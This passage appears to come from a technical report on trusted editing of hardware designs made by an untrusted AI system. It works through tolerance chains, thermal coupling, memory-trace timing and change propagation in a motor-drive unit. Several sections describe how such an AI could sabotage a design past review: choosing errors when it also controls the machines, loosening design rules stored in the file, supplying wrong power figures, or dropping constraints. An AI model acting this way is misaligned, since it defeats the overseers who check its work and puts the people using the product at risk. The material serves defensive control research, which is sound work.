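Dong and colleagues also trained a small language model to supply constraints for histories that had lost them. The model was not given the edit in advance. Its best overall success rates were 52.4 percent on academic edits and 29.0 percent on industrial ones. When the researchers kept the model's constraints in the edited sketch but restored the original constraints in all the others, industrial success rose to 41.0 percent. Every additional success came from a part that had previously failed to reproduce its own starting shape, so errors in sketches that the editor never touched had spoiled those parts before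 the edit began.

A set of constraints can be nearly correct and still lack an important one. In one academic example, the model's constraints scored 0.955 out of 1 for agreement with the originals. After an edit to a diameter, the part rebuilt normally at the requested size and 21 other relations and dimensions held, but a circle and an arc that were supposed to share a centre had centres 0.289 mm apart. If a shaft had to pass through both features, that offset could stop it from fitting. A trusted editor who receives a poorly constrained design therefore can't rely on a small model to fill in the missing constraints, and has to check each important relation individually.

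### A tolerance chain in the motor-drive unit

A perfectly constrained model still gives every part its exact intended size, but real parts vary. A tolerance is the amount of variation the client will accept. When several parts stack up, their variations combine in a tolerance chain.

In the motor-drive unit, the chain runs from the housing floor up through the standoffs, board, transistor and heat sink to the lid. The space left under the lid is the housing's inside height minus the other four dimensions.

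| Part | Dimension (mm) | Tolerance (mm) | Tolerance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, inside height | 40.0 | ± 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Standoff | 10.0 | ± 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Board | 1.6 | ± 0.16 | 0.0256 |
| Transistor | 4.5 | ± 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Heat sink | 23.4 | ± 0.10 | 0.0100 |

Gap = 40.0 − 10.0 − 1.6 − 4.5 − 23.4 = 0.5 mm

The cautious way to combine the tolerances is to add them. If the housing is as short as allowed and everything inside it is as tall as allowed, the gap shrinks by 0.61 mm. The worst-case range is therefore 0.5 ± 0.61 mm, or −0.11 to 1.11 mm. A negative gap means the heat sink reaches the lid before the lid is fully closed, so the untrusted design never guaranteed a fit.

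It is very unlikely that all five parts will be at their worst limits at once. If their errors are independent, some will cancel. The variances add, so the combined tolerance is the root-sum-square:

√(0.0225 + 0.0100 + 0.0256 + 0.0100 + 0.0100) = √0.0781 ≈ 0.28 mm

This gives a gap of 0.5 ± 0.28 mm. If each tolerance represents three standard deviations of a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.28/3 ≈ 0.093 mm. A gap of zero is then 5.4 standard deviations below the average, and about one unit in 25 million would interfere.

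The trusted editor changes the board's thickness from 1.6 to 2.0 mm. In the CAD model, the mates still hold and lift the transistor and the heat sink by 0.4 mm, which reduces the gap to 0.1 mm. A check for overlapping parts finds none, because the model uses the intended sizes. But a gap of zero is now only 0.1/0.093 ≈ 1.07 standard deviations below the average, so with a normal distribution, the heat sink would touch the lid before the lid has closed in about 14 percent of units. The boards would pass inspection, since any board between 1.84 and 2.16 mm meets the new drawing. If the board's tolerance grew in proportion to its thickness, to ± 0.20 mm, the share of units affected would be about 16 percent.

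The CAD program gives no warning because the gap is only a result of the other dimensions. If the designer had also added a mate that kept the lid 0.5 mm above the heat sink, the thicker board would have contradicted it, and the editor would have seen an error. Over-constraining a model can therefore help reveal a conflict. Any repair has to recover the missing 0.4 mm elsewhere in the chain.

The estimate of 14 percent depends on the errors being independent. More generally, the variance of the gap is

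σ² = Σ σᵢ² + 2 Σ aᵢaⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ,

where the second sum runs over pairs of parts, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between their errors, and a is +1 for the housing and −1 for the parts inside it. Suppose that one mould forms both the housing and the standoffs, so that both come out tall or short together. Their errors then partly cancel. With perfect correlation, about 9 percent of units would interfere. If instead one badly set machine made both the standoffs and the heat sinks too tall, their errors would add up, and the figure would be about 17 percent.

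A steady bias can cause more interference than correlation does. If a supplier's boards were all 0.10 mm too thick, they would still meet the tolerance, but the average gap would be zero and half of the units would interfere. The assumption about three standard deviations may also be wrong. If sizes were spread evenly across their permitted ranges instead of clustering near the middle, about 27 percent of units would interfere.

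Root-sum-square also does not protect against someone who chooses the errors. In the original design, making the housing 0.10 mm too short and each of the other four parts 0.10 mm too tall would use up the whole 0.5 mm gap, yet all five parts would pass inspection. This would almost never happen by chance, but an AI system that controlled the manufacturing machines as well as the design could arrange it. If that is possible, the client should use the worst-case sum or measure the gap in finished units.

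### The Hyatt Regency walkways

An edit can also change how much load a part carries even when every part still fits. On July 17, 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency in Kansas City collapsed, killing 113 people and injuring 186 by the official count. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) traced the collapse to connections that were too weak and to a late change in the steel rods that held up the walkways.

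The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor walkway. In the original drawings, each rod ran unbroken from the ceiling through a beam of the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway. Each beam rested on its own nut and washer on the rod, so the nut under the fourth-floor beam had to support only the fourth-floor walkway, even though the rod above it carried both.

The steel fabricator's drawings replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. The upper rod ran from the ceiling to the fourth-floor beam. The lower rod hung from the same beam, 102 mm to one side, and held up the second-floor walkway. The fourth-floor beam now had to pass the weight of both walkways to the upper rod through a single nut.

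Under the design loads, the change doubled the force on each fourth-floor connection between rod and beam, from about 90 to 181 kilonewtons. The force in the rods and at the second-floor connections stayed the same, so an editor who compared only the old and new rods would have found no difference in load.

The Bureau concluded that the connections in the original design would also have been too weak, with only about 60 percent of the strength expected under the building code, but that they could have carried the loads present on the night of the collapse. The change removed a safety margin that was already too small. The fourth-floor connections as built could carry about 83 kilonewtons on average, while the most heavily loaded one had to carry about 84 from the weight of the structure alone. With people on the walkways, its load rose to an estimated 95 kilonewtons, only about half of what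 the code required designers to allow for. When one connection failed, the others had too little spare strength to take over its load. The third-floor walkway, which hung separately from the ceiling with no second walkway below it, stayed up.

The fabricator made the change to simplify assembly, according to the Online Ethics Center. It testified that it had telephoned the engineers for approval, but they denied receiving the call. STRUCTURE magazine's *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered* reports that the engineers' project manager approved the change conditionally, but the fabricator never submitted the formal request that would have led to a final review. Even so, the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all put review stamps on the drawings that showed the two rods.

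## Thermal budgets and signal integrity

A tolerance chain runs through parts that touch one another, but heat and electrical noise also link parts that share no mate, net or dimension. The other two suspect items in the motor-drive unit, the transistor's switching setting and the unexplained route of one memory trace, both affect their neighbours through heat or noise.

### How parts heat one another

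Every component that uses power gives off heat, and some of that heat warms the components around it. Once the temperatures have settled, the temperature of part i is

T_i = T_ambient + Σⱼ R_ij P_j.

T_ambient is the temperature of the surroundings, well away from the parts. P_j is the heat that part j gives off, in watts. R_ij is a thermal resistance, the number of degrees that each watt from part j adds to part i's temperature. The sum includes part i itself, so R₁₁ gives the effect of part 1 on its own temperature, and R₁₂ gives the effect of part 2 on part 1. Engineers usually state R in kelvins per watt (K/W), and a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius.

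onsemi's *How To Use Thermal Data Found in Data Sheets* (2006), a guide from a chip manufacturer, explains two properties that make the formula easy to use. The contributions from different parts simply add up, and any two parts heat each other by the same amount per watt, so R₁₂ = R₂₁. Both properties hold as long as doubling the power doubles the temperature rise.

Let the transistor in the motor-drive unit be part 1 and the processor part 2. The surroundings are at 50 °C, R₁₁ is 4 K/W, R₂₂ is 6 K/W, and R₁₂ and R₂₁ are both 1.5 K/W. The transistor gives off 10 W and must stay at or below 110 °C. The processor gives off 5 W and must stay at or below 98 °C. In the untrusted design,

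T₁ = 50 + 4 × 10 + 1.5 × 5 = 97.5 °C
T₂ = 50 + 1.5 × 10 + 6 × 5 = 95 °C.

The reviewer thinks that the transistor switches suspiciously fast. Slower switching looks like the cautious choice because sharp changes in voltage create high-frequency noise. Texas Instruments' *High-Speed Layout Guidelines* (2006) recommends adjusting the rise and fall times of a clock chip's signals for this reason. But slower switching also produces more heat. As Nexperia's *LFPAK MOSFET thermal design guide* (2023) explains, a power transistor loses energy while it changes between on and off, because it then has a voltage across it and a current through it at the same time. A slower change makes this period longer. Suppose the edit raises the transistor's loss to 13 W:

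T₁ = 50 + 4 × 13 + 1.5 × 5 = 109.5 °C
T₂ = 50 + 1.5 × 13 + 6 × 5 = 99.5 °C.

The transistor stays 0.5 °C below its limit, but the processor, which the editor did not change, is now 1.5 °C over its own. The transistor's limit would have allowed it to give off another 3.1 W, but the processor's 3 °C margin allowed only 2 W. The usable margin of the transistor setting therefore depends on a limit in another component's data sheet.

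The calculation should include separate lines for the memory chip and the board. FR-4, the usual glass-fibre board laminate, can withstand about 130 °C according to Nexperia, while the silicon inside a power transistor can withstand 175 °C. A transistor within its own temperature rating can therefore overheat the board beneath it.

### Where the thermal resistances come from

Electronics Cooling's *So Many Chips, So Little Time* (2006) describes how engineers find the values of R. They give one chip 1 W of power and leave the others off. The chips that are off warm up too, so the engineers record how much every chip warms up. They repeat this with each chip powered in turn.

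The article tests the formula against a detailed simulation of four chips in one package. For the hottest point on each chip, the formula's result was too high by up to 3 percent. This supports the arithmetic but is weaker evidence about real products, because the simulation assumed that air carries heat away equally well at every temperature. The formula needs an extra term that depends on total power when a product relies on air that moves only because it is warm. The motor-drive unit would need this term if its closed housing had no fan.

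A trusted editor can't safely take the values from a data sheet either. In onsemi's example, the same component had a thermal resistance of 45 K/W on a symmetrical test board and 31 K/W on a board with more copper at one of the component's two leads. Nearby heat sources and airflow also change the result. Chang and Gupta add that engineers must recalculate all the values after any significant change to the positions of the chips, the spacing between them or the material that conducts heat away. An edit that moves a part therefore also changes R.

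If the values came from the untrusted designer, the editor can test them on a prototype. onsemi suggests that the calculation include places that are easy to measure, such as a point on the board. If the measured temperature there differs much from the predicted one, heat is not flowing as modeled, and the predicted temperatures inside the chips are doubtful too.

### When heat produces more heat

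So far, each part's power has stayed fixed as it warmed up. In a real chip, some current leaks through transistors that are switched off, and this leakage increases with temperature. *Leakage Power Dependent Temperature Estimation to Predict Thermal Runaway in FinFET Circuits* (Choi, Bansal and colleagues) approximates the main leakage current as A·exp(−B/T), where A and B are constants for the transistor and T is its absolute temperature. Leakage adds heat, which raises the temperature and increases the leakage further.

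Suppose each extra degree makes a part give off s more watts. Those watts warm the part by another R × s degrees, which produce more heat in turn. A rise that would have been ΔT at fixed power becomes

ΔT (1 + Rs + (Rs)² + …) = ΔT / (1 − Rs),

provided that Rs is below 1. If Rs is 1 or more, every degree leads to at least one further degree and the temperature never settles. This is thermal runaway.

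*Energy Calculus* (2026) estimates that the static power of current datacenter processors, which is mostly leakage, rises by 0.5 to 1 percent per degree. If 1 W of the motor-drive processor's 5 W is leakage that rises by 1 percent per degree, s is 0.01 W per degree and Rs is 0.06. The edit then warms the processor by 4.8 °C instead of 4.5 °C. Runaway would require s to be about 17 times as large.

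The same feedback matters more for the power transistor because its margin is thin. Its resistance when switched on increases with temperature, and so does the heat from the current flowing through it. Suppose this heat accounts for 5 W of the transistor's loss and grows by 0.5 percent per degree. Rs is then 4 × 0.025 = 0.1, and the edit warms the transistor by 13.3 °C instead of 12 °C. The transistor reaches 110.8 °C and fails, although it had seemed to pass without the feedback.

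In practice s isn't constant, because leakage rises more steeply as temperature increases. eeNews Europe's *Predicting thermal runaway* explains the consequences with a graph of power against temperature. A straight line with slope 1/R shows how much heat the cooling can remove, and a rising curve shows how much heat the device produces. If they cross twice, the device settles at the cooler crossing unless something pushes it past the hotter one. If they don't cross, it overheats as soon as it is switched on. Warmer surroundings or poorer cooling bring the two crossings closer together. An extra 3 W from the transistor has the same effect on the processor as a 4.5 °C rise in the temperature of its surroundings, so an edit to one part can bring another closer to runaway.

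Bhat, Gumussoy and Ogras (2018), in *Power-Temperature Stability and Safety Analysis for Multiprocessor Systems*, measured this feedback in a mobile processor. When they increased its workload, its power jumped to 0.9 W, then kept climbing at constant workload until the chip settled at 1.2 W and 69 °C. With a heavier workload, it settled at 2.6 W and 93 °C. This was stable but too hot, above the temperature at which the chip slows itself down for protection. In a motor drive, overheating might therefore first appear as control software that responds late.

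In 2006 simulations by Choi and colleagues, a circuit with a package resistance of 0.8 K/W went into thermal runaway at a leakage level 20 percent lower than it could tolerate at 0.6 K/W. The simulated transistors were a forecast of future technology, but leakage is still substantial. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) estimates that, in a current Nvidia processor with coolant at 60 °C, leakage adds about 30 percent to the energy used for switching. An editor who trims a heat sink to restore the gap under a lid should therefore repeat the thermal calculation with temperature-dependent power.

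### A memory trace that arrives late

Powers and Cruz (2000), in *Measurements and Modelling of Delay Lines on Printed Circuit Boards*, give the speed of a signal on a circuit board as v = c/√ε, where c is the speed of light and ε measures how much the board material slows the signal. With their value of ε = 4.3 for FR-4, a signal takes about 6.9 picoseconds (ps, trillionths of a second) to travel 1 mm.

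The memory bus sends eight bits side by side, along with a timing signal, called a strobe, that tells the receiving chip when to read them. Each bit must stay steady for a short time before and after that moment. A bit that arrives later than the rest cuts into this time. Engineers call the difference in arrival times skew and limit it by making the traces in a group the same length.

The trusted editor doesn't understand why the suspect trace takes an odd route, so the editor gives it a more conventional one that happens to be 8 mm longer. The signal now arrives

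8 × 6.9 ≈ 55 ps

later than before. If the group was well matched and its allowance is 25 ps, the edit uses more than twice the allowance. The longest detour that would have fitted is 3.6 mm. For comparison, at 3,200 million bits per second each bit lasts 312.5 ps.

Real skew allowances vary widely. Texas Instruments lists a limit of 25 ps between strobe and data for one design with LPDDR4, a low-power type of memory. For a design with the related DDR4 memory, Texas Instruments (2022) allows only 2 ps, or about 0.3 mm of trace. Intel's *PCB Design Guidelines (HSSI, EMIF, MIPI, True Differential, PDN) User Guide* allows data to arrive up to 43 ps after the strobe on one of its LPDDR4 boards. The longer trace would exceed all three limits.

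It could still be acceptable elsewhere on the same board. Texas Instruments' *AM62Ax, AM62Px, AM62Dx LPDDR4 Board Design and Layout Guidelines* (2023) allows 75 ps of skew between the clock and the address and control signals, because the processor can correct for differences between individual signals. If someone disables this correction, the traces have to match closely. The limit on a trace can therefore depend on a setting that isn't in the board file.

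Traces of equal length can also have different delays, because signals travel faster on the surface of a board than between its inner layers. Texas Instruments' DDR4 guidelines correct for this by dividing the length of a surface trace by 1.1. If an editor moved a 30 mm trace from an inner layer to the surface without changing its length, its signal would arrive about 19 ps early.

### Why lengthening the other traces can backfire

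If the suspect trace has to keep its new route, the other traces in its group must become longer too. Texas Instruments' LPDDR4 guidelines call this the only practical way to match delays on a board. A group typically has eight data traces, one trace that marks data for the memory to ignore, and two for the strobe. Ten of these eleven traces would each need another 8 mm, a total of 80 mm of copper. With traces 0.1 mm wide and the recommended spacing of three widths from centre to centre, the extra copper would occupy about 24 mm², usually in one of the most crowded parts of the board. The DDR4 guidelines require matching only within each group of eight bits, which limits how many traces must change.

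Designers add length to a trace by folding it back and forth in a pattern called a serpentine or meander. The folds bring parts of the trace close to each other, and often to neighbouring traces, which increases crosstalk. Crosstalk is the unwanted signal that a trace's electric and magnetic fields create in nearby traces when its voltage or current changes.

Crosstalk inside a serpentine also makes the signal arrive earlier than the trace's length suggests. Powers and Cruz measured this on a test board with traces of equal length, some straight and others with a folded section that should have delayed the signal by 340 ps. The signal arrived 30 ps early when the folded segments were 0.38 mm apart from centre to centre, and 50 ps early, an error of about 15 percent, when they were 0.25 mm apart. A designer who checked only length would have believed that these traces matched. With the same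 15 percent error, each added 8 mm in the memory bus would supply only about 47 of the required 55 ps. That shortfall may be acceptable with an allowance of 25 ps, but not with one of 2 ps.

According to Signal Consulting's *Serpentine Delays*, crosstalk can shorten a serpentine's delay by up to four times the percentage of its signal that a trace induces in its neighbour. In one common layout that percentage is about 6, so the delay can shrink by up to about 24 percent. Squeezing the folds together may therefore save no space, because the trace needs more folds to produce the same delay. Lengthening the folds can also cause trouble, because if a signal takes too long to travel along each fold and back, crosstalk distorts it instead of advancing it. For a signal that rises in 100 ps, Signal Consulting puts the maximum fold length at about 2.5 mm. Spreading the folds out avoids both problems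 but takes up more of the board.

### Impedance and the return path

A trace also has to keep a nearly constant impedance, which is the ratio of voltage to current in a signal travelling along it. Where the impedance changes from Z₀ to Z₁, part of the signal bounces back. Powers and Cruz give the reflected share as

ρ = (Z₁ − Z₀) / (Z₁ + Z₀).

Suppose an editor thinks that part of a 50-ohm trace is suspiciously thin and widens it, which lowers the impedance of that part to 40 ohms. About 11 percent of the signal's voltage then reflects where the width changes, with its sign reversed. The trace would carry a steady current better but a fast signal worse. Some variation is acceptable. Texas Instruments' *High-Speed Layout Guidelines* (2018) gives a tolerance of 15 percent for USB 2.0, and Powers and Cruz found values from about 55 to 65 ohms among their test traces.

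Current that flows out along a trace must flow back. On most fast boards it returns through a ground plane, a sheet of copper on a neighbouring layer, and at high frequencies it stays almost directly beneath the trace. If the plane has a gap there, the current has to go around it. Signal Consulting's *Crossing the River* explains that this detour adds inductance, which slows the signal's edges and can cause crosstalk and radio interference. *Slots in GND Planes*, from In Compliance Magazine, describes a demonstration board that could route a clock signal either over a slot or over unbroken copper. Emissions from the two paths differed by more than 25 decibels, or roughly 18-fold in signal strength.

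An editor can therefore spoil the signal on a memory trace without touching the trace, by cutting a gap in the copper below. Fang, Hwang and colleagues note in *Analysis of Electromagnetic Interference Problems Caused by Split Reference Plane* that designers divide the ground plane to keep noisy power currents away from sensitive circuits, but that this breaks the return path of any trace that crosses the division. *Traces in Proximity to Gaps in Return Planes* used laboratory measurements and simulations to examine gaps between parallel traces. In most arrangements the gaps failed to reduce crosstalk, and in some they made it worse. Such gaps do help when two circuits interfere through a shared stretch of ground copper, but this is rarely the main problem above 1 MHz. A gap might keep the slower motor currents away from a sensor but do nothing to protect the memory bus, or harm the bus if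 one of its traces crosses the gap. If a crossing is unavoidable, Texas Instruments recommends placing small capacitors across the gap, close to the trace, so that the high-frequency current can cross.

### Moving a hot part

After the transistor edit, the processor is at 99.5 °C. Moving the transistor farther from the processor is the obvious remedy, but it lengthens the trace that carries the transistor's control signal. The extra inductance can make the control voltage overshoot, which works against the edit's original purpose of reducing noise. The heat sink also moves, and it may have less room under the lid in its new position.

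The editor could move the processor instead. Suppose that a shift of 10 mm reduces R₁₂ from 1.5 to 1.2 K/W. With the transistor still at 13 W, the processor's temperature falls to

50 + 1.2 × 13 + 6 × 5 = 95.6 °C,

which is acceptable. But if the memory chip stays where it is, the traces that join the two chips may each need another 10 mm, which adds 69 ps. Even if the editor keeps them perfectly matched, a clock signal that used to take 200 ps now takes 269. Texas Instruments' LPDDR4 guidelines set a maximum of 250 ps unless a detailed analysis shows that the signal is still good enough.

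The thermal repair may not work either. If the new position has less copper around it to spread the heat, R₂₂ might rise from 6 to 6.5 K/W. The processor would then be at 98.1 °C, just over its limit, and memory timing would also be worse.

Signal Consulting's *When Everything Matters* describes how engineers once gave power, cooling and electronics separate budgets with separate margins. In a tightly packed product, one more chip might cause crosstalk, block the airflow to other chips or overload the power supply. According to the article, better software probably can't make such designs manageable. But it was written when people had to do all the checking. An AI system that can run many simulations may cope better, although more checking can't add margin that a design lacks.

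### What a design-rule check can detect

A basic design-rule check covers the shapes and connections in a board file, and can compare trace lengths if the file defines which traces must match. It is fast and repeatable, and a trusted editor can run it after every edit. But it doesn't calculate temperatures or signal behavior.

| Edit | Basic design-rule check | Simulation or measurement |
|---|---|---|
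| Transistor switches more slowly | No change, since the copper is the same | Processor too hot at 99.5 °C |
| Memory trace 8 mm longer | Error only if the file has a matching rule | Signal about 55 ps late |
| Other traces folded to match | Equal lengths, so no error | Signals earlier than their lengths suggest |
| Ground plane cut near the memory bus | No error if clearances are legal | Slower edges and more interference |

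Some layout programs also check for problems such as traces that cross a gap in a plane, but these checks depend on correct settings too. This is a weakness in trusted editing because the untrusted designer may have written the rules stored in the file. If it left out a matching rule or made one too loose, the board can pass despite exceeding the chip manufacturers' limits. The editor should therefore re-enter the limits from the manufacturers' documents.

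Delay reports from layout programs fall somewhere between a rule check and a simulation. Texas Instruments' LPDDR4 guidelines warn that these reports assume a constant signal speed. The guidelines recommend using less than 20 percent of the skew limit at this stage, or less than 5 ps of a 25 ps limit, and require a full simulation afterwards. That simulation must include the chips' output circuits, their packages, the board and the power supply, and cover variations in manufacturing, voltage and temperature.

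Simulations also depend on judgement. Powers and Cruz built a model of their folded traces that predicted the early arrival and its approximate size, though it did not match the measurements exactly. Their simulator treated distant segments as if they affected one another instantly, faster than light could travel between them, so Powers and Cruz removed those effects by hand. A thermal simulation depends on how many watts each part gives off. If the untrusted designer supplied those numbers, any errors in them will carry into the results, even if the simulator is independent.

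Measurement avoids that problem, but someone has to build the board first. The test conditions also have to match the operating conditions. On a workbench at 25 °C, the edited unit's processor would reach only about 74.5 °C and appear safe. The transistor would be harder to judge because, according to Nexperia, a power transistor cooled through its base may be up to 10 °C hotter inside than on top of its case. A reading from the outside therefore couldn't show whether half a degree of margin was left.

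## How far an edit reaches

When a local edit breaks a constraint, something else has to change. The edit region is the set of parts and parameters that the trusted editor may change. The interface values around that region, such as hole positions and supply voltages, form the frozen boundary and must stay fixed. If the region is too small, no values inside it will satisfy every constraint. If it is too large, a less skilled editor ends up redesigning much of a product that the client wanted to keep.

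An editor can predict the region from how changes have spread through similar products, or compute it from the equations that link the design's values.

### What records of past changes show

Giffin and colleagues (2009), in *Change propagation analysis in complex technical systems*, examined 41,500 change requests from the eight-year design of a complex sensor system. They assigned the requests to 46 areas of the system and traced which ones had led to others. Engineers carried out only 48.2 percent of the proposed changes.

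Some areas passed on more changes than they received. Giffin and colleagues compare the two numbers with an index,

(changes out − changes in) / (changes out + changes in),

which runs from −1 to +1. An area that triggers six changes elsewhere and receives two scores 0.5. Areas with positive scores are "multipliers" and areas with negative scores are "absorbers". A suspect item in a multiplier deserves a wider search for side effects.

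An absorber can turn into a multiplier. Pasqual (2010), in *Multilayer Network Modeling of Change Propagation for Engineering Change Management*, a thesis on the same sensor program, explains that parts usually start with some margin and absorb changes until it runs out, then pass changes on. A heavily optimized design from an AI system may therefore have little margin, and so few absorbers, even before anyone edits it.

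Pasqual counted 36,184 changes in the sensor program that no earlier change had triggered, and 91 percent of them triggered no others. Only five led to a fifth generation of changes, and none went beyond that. But about 80 percent of the program's changes were small, and the system was mostly software. Engineers at Westland Helicopters told researchers that a change rarely occurs alone, although they agreed that it usually stops spreading within four generations. Changes to a motor-drive unit, with its heat and tight fits, probably spread more like changes to a helicopter.

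Pasqual also found that 22 percent of the steps from one change to the next were between areas with no documented direct interface. A lead engineer explained that people under time pressure sometimes bypassed the intended structure, for example by adding a setting to a shared file that their area wasn't supposed to use. An editor who checked only the documented neighbours would have missed these effects. Areas with more connections tended to be involved in more spreading, but the correlation was only 0.4.

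Change activity peaked late in the program, when integration and functional testing revealed faults that needed rework. Giffin and colleagues note that an earlier study had predicted otherwise. The late peak suggests that many problems were hard to see until engineers put the areas together, so checking an edit one part at a time could miss them.

*Unpleasant surprises in the design of complex products* uses case studies from an aerospace and an automotive company to explain why changes spread. It identifies three conditions: too little margin between coupled components, changes that encroach on design constraints, and shortcomings in the tools and processes for managing changes. All three could affect the motor-drive unit. The thicker board uses up most of the gap under the lid, a relocated heat sink might enter space reserved for a connector, and a basic design-rule check doesn't calculate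 the processor's temperature.

### The Change Prediction Method

The best-known prediction technique, the Change Prediction Method, grew out of the helicopter research described in *Predicting change propagation in complex design* (2001). For each pair of directly linked parts, experienced engineers estimate how likely a change in one is to force a change in the other, and how much of the other part's design would have to be redone if it did. The first estimate goes into a likelihood matrix and the second into an impact matrix.

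*Defining system boundaries in change propagation analysis* (Koh, Caldwell and Clarkson, 2018) uses the values 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for nil, low, medium and high. The table applies this scale to three parts of the motor-drive unit, using invented estimates. Each cell gives the likelihood and then the impact.

| Affected part | Change starts in board | Change starts in heat sink | Change starts in housing |
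|---|---|---|---|
| Board | – | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Heat sink | 0.50, 0.50 | – | 0.50, 0.25 |
| Housing | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.25 | – |

A change to the board has a 0.25 chance of directly forcing a change to the housing. It can also force a change to the heat sink, which in turn forces one to the housing. The likelihood of this indirect route is 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375. Ariyo, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Predicting Change Propagation on Different Levels of Granularity*, give the formula for combining routes, which is 1 minus the chance that every route fails:

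1 − (1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.375) ≈ 0.53.

The housing is therefore about twice as likely to change as the direct link suggests.

To include impact, multiply each route's likelihood by the impact of its last step. This gives 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 for the direct route and 0.375 × 0.25 ≈ 0.094 for the indirect one. Combining them in the same way gives a risk of about 0.21, which is roughly the share of the housing's design that the editor should expect to redo on average. Dividing by 0.53 gives the share if the housing has to change at all, about 39 percent. (Koh and colleagues also include a factor that limits long chains, which this example leaves out.)

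These numbers rest on engineers' opinions, and Keller, Eckert and Clarkson (2006) point out in *Heuristics for Change Prediction* that even experts find it very hard to estimate likelihoods correctly. The estimates also describe a typical change, so the same 0.25 applies whether the board becomes 0.01 mm or 1 mm thicker. They become outdated as the design develops unless someone updates them each time an edit uses up margin.

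The formula is only approximate for routes that share a link, because those routes are not independent. According to *Can Change Prediction Help Prioritise Redesign Work in Future Engineering Systems?* (Wynn, Caldwell and Clarkson, 2010), the method also assumes that each part changes only once, whereas real changes often loop back to where they began, as they did in the shower with two valves.

The number of routes also grows very fast. For a diesel engine model with 41 parts and 254 direct links, Keller and colleagues estimated about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ routes. Limiting routes to six links reduces this to about 1.9 million. They also tried three much simpler measures: the length of the shortest route between two parts, the number of links to cut to separate them, and the number of neighbours they share. Together these explained 58 percent of the variation in the method's likelihoods for the engine.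 An editor with a list of connections but no expert estimates could start with these measures.

Keller and colleagues report that the full method's predictions for the diesel engine matched both past changes and the expectations of experienced designers. But Cambridge Advanced Modeller's *Using CPM for risk prediction*, a tutorial for software that implements the method, says that few if any such tools have been evaluated quantitatively. Industry also doesn't seem to depend on them. For *Design Change Propagation in Complex Systems*, Willis interviewed 32 experienced technical professionals and found no standard formal approach that most of their organizations had adopted. They collaborated mainly through informal communication. Relying on this is a problem for trusted editing, because the designer who could best answer the editor's questions is the untrusted AI system.

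An editor may not need to model the whole product. Koh and colleagues ranked the 32 parts of a diesel engine by their risk of change, then repeated the analysis with some of the parts left out. When the partial models followed the boundaries of sub-assemblies, their rankings had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the full model's. Removing half of the parts at random lowered the correlations to between 0.65 and 0.81. The smallest model based on sub-assemblies had only 14 parts and still reached 0.97, so following those boundaries mattered more than including many parts.

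However, the researchers compared the partial models with the full model's predictions rather than with actual changes, and only for the parts that appeared in both. A model of the transistor and its heat sink might rank those two parts correctly but not show that the processor will overheat.

### Following the equations

The second approach begins with the design's equations. *Reduction of Constraint Systems* (Ait-Aoudia, Jegou and Michelucci, 2014) describes how to divide a large system of equations into small groups and put the groups in order. Its purpose was to solve CAD sketches faster, but the same order shows how far an edit can reach.

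Suppose the untrusted designer linked four dimensions of the motor-drive unit, all in millimetres: the board thickness a, the standoff height b, the heat sink height c, and the length d of a clip that holds the heat sink down.

- e1: a = 1.6
- e2: a + b + c = 35.0, which leaves room for the transistor and a 0.5 mm gap under the lid
- e3: c − b = 13.4, a rule that balances the airflow above and below the board
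- e4: d − c = 3.0

The solution is a = 1.6, b = 10.0, c = 23.4 and d = 26.4.

To analyse the system, a program draws one point for each equation and one for each unknown, and joins each equation to the unknowns in it. It then looks for a matching, a set of joined pairs in which no equation or unknown appears twice. A maximum matching has as many pairs as possible. Here, the program can pair e1 with a, e2 with b, e3 with c, and e4 with d.

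Each equation now determines one unknown and takes its other unknowns as inputs. Equation e1 gives a without any input. Equation e2 gives b from a and c, and e3 gives c from b. Because b and c depend on each other, the program must solve for them together. Ait-Aoudia and colleagues call such a group irreducible. Equation e4 then gives d from c. The program therefore solves for a, then b and c together, then d. Pairing e2 with c and e3 with b would have produced the same groups.

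In a larger system, the program draws an arrow from each unknown to those that depend on it and looks for loops. Unknowns that depend on one another through loops belong to the same irreducible block. Finding the blocks is fast even for large designs, because the program never has to list every path along the arrows. Solving block by block also saves time. In one small sketch, Ait-Aoudia and colleagues found it 20 times as fast as solving all the equations at once.

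The arrows also show which dimensions an edit can change. Suppose the editor changes e4 so that the clip must be 4 mm longer than the heat sink is tall. The clip's length, d, becomes 27.4 mm, and nothing else changes because d appears in no other equation. If the editor instead changes e1 to a = 2.0, then b + c must equal 33.0. The new values are b = 9.8, c = 23.2 and d = 26.2, so all four dimensions have changed. A change to e2 or e3 can change b, c and d but not a.

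The edit region for a changed equation is therefore the block that contains it and every block that depends on that block, directly or indirectly. In this case the reviewer flagged the board's thickness, which is the worst of the four dimensions to change because the other three depend on it.

### When the equations don't fit together

An editor may also want to set a value that the equations already determine. Suppose the reviewer suspects the standoffs and the editor fixes their height with a new equation, e5: b = 9.0. There are now five equations for four unknowns, so one equation cannot be matched to an unknown of its own.

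The Dulmage–Mendelsohn decomposition, which Ait-Aoudia and colleagues take from graph theory, separates the over-constrained and under-constrained parts of a system from the well-constrained part, which has as many equations as unknowns. The program starts at an unpaired equation, moves to the unknowns in it, then to the equations paired with those unknowns, and so on. Everything it reaches is over-constrained. To find the under-constrained part, it starts at an unpaired unknown, moves to the equations that contain it, then to the unknowns paired with those equations, and so on. Whatever remains is well-constrained.

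| System | Over-constrained | Well-constrained | Under-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 to e4 | None | All equations and unknowns | None |
| With e5 added | e1, e2, e3, e5; a, b, c | e4; d | None |
| With e3 missing | None | e1; a | e2, e4; b, c, d |

With e5 added, the table shows that the editor has to drop or relax e1, e2 or e3 to keep the standoffs at 9.0 mm. Changing the clip rule would not help. The decomposition doesn't show which of the three equations are real requirements and which are only the designer's preferences.

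If the untrusted designer left out e3, then b, c and d have infinitely many solutions. Thickening the board could then produce a CAD model that satisfies every stored equation but blocks the airflow. The editor should restore e3 before making the edit.

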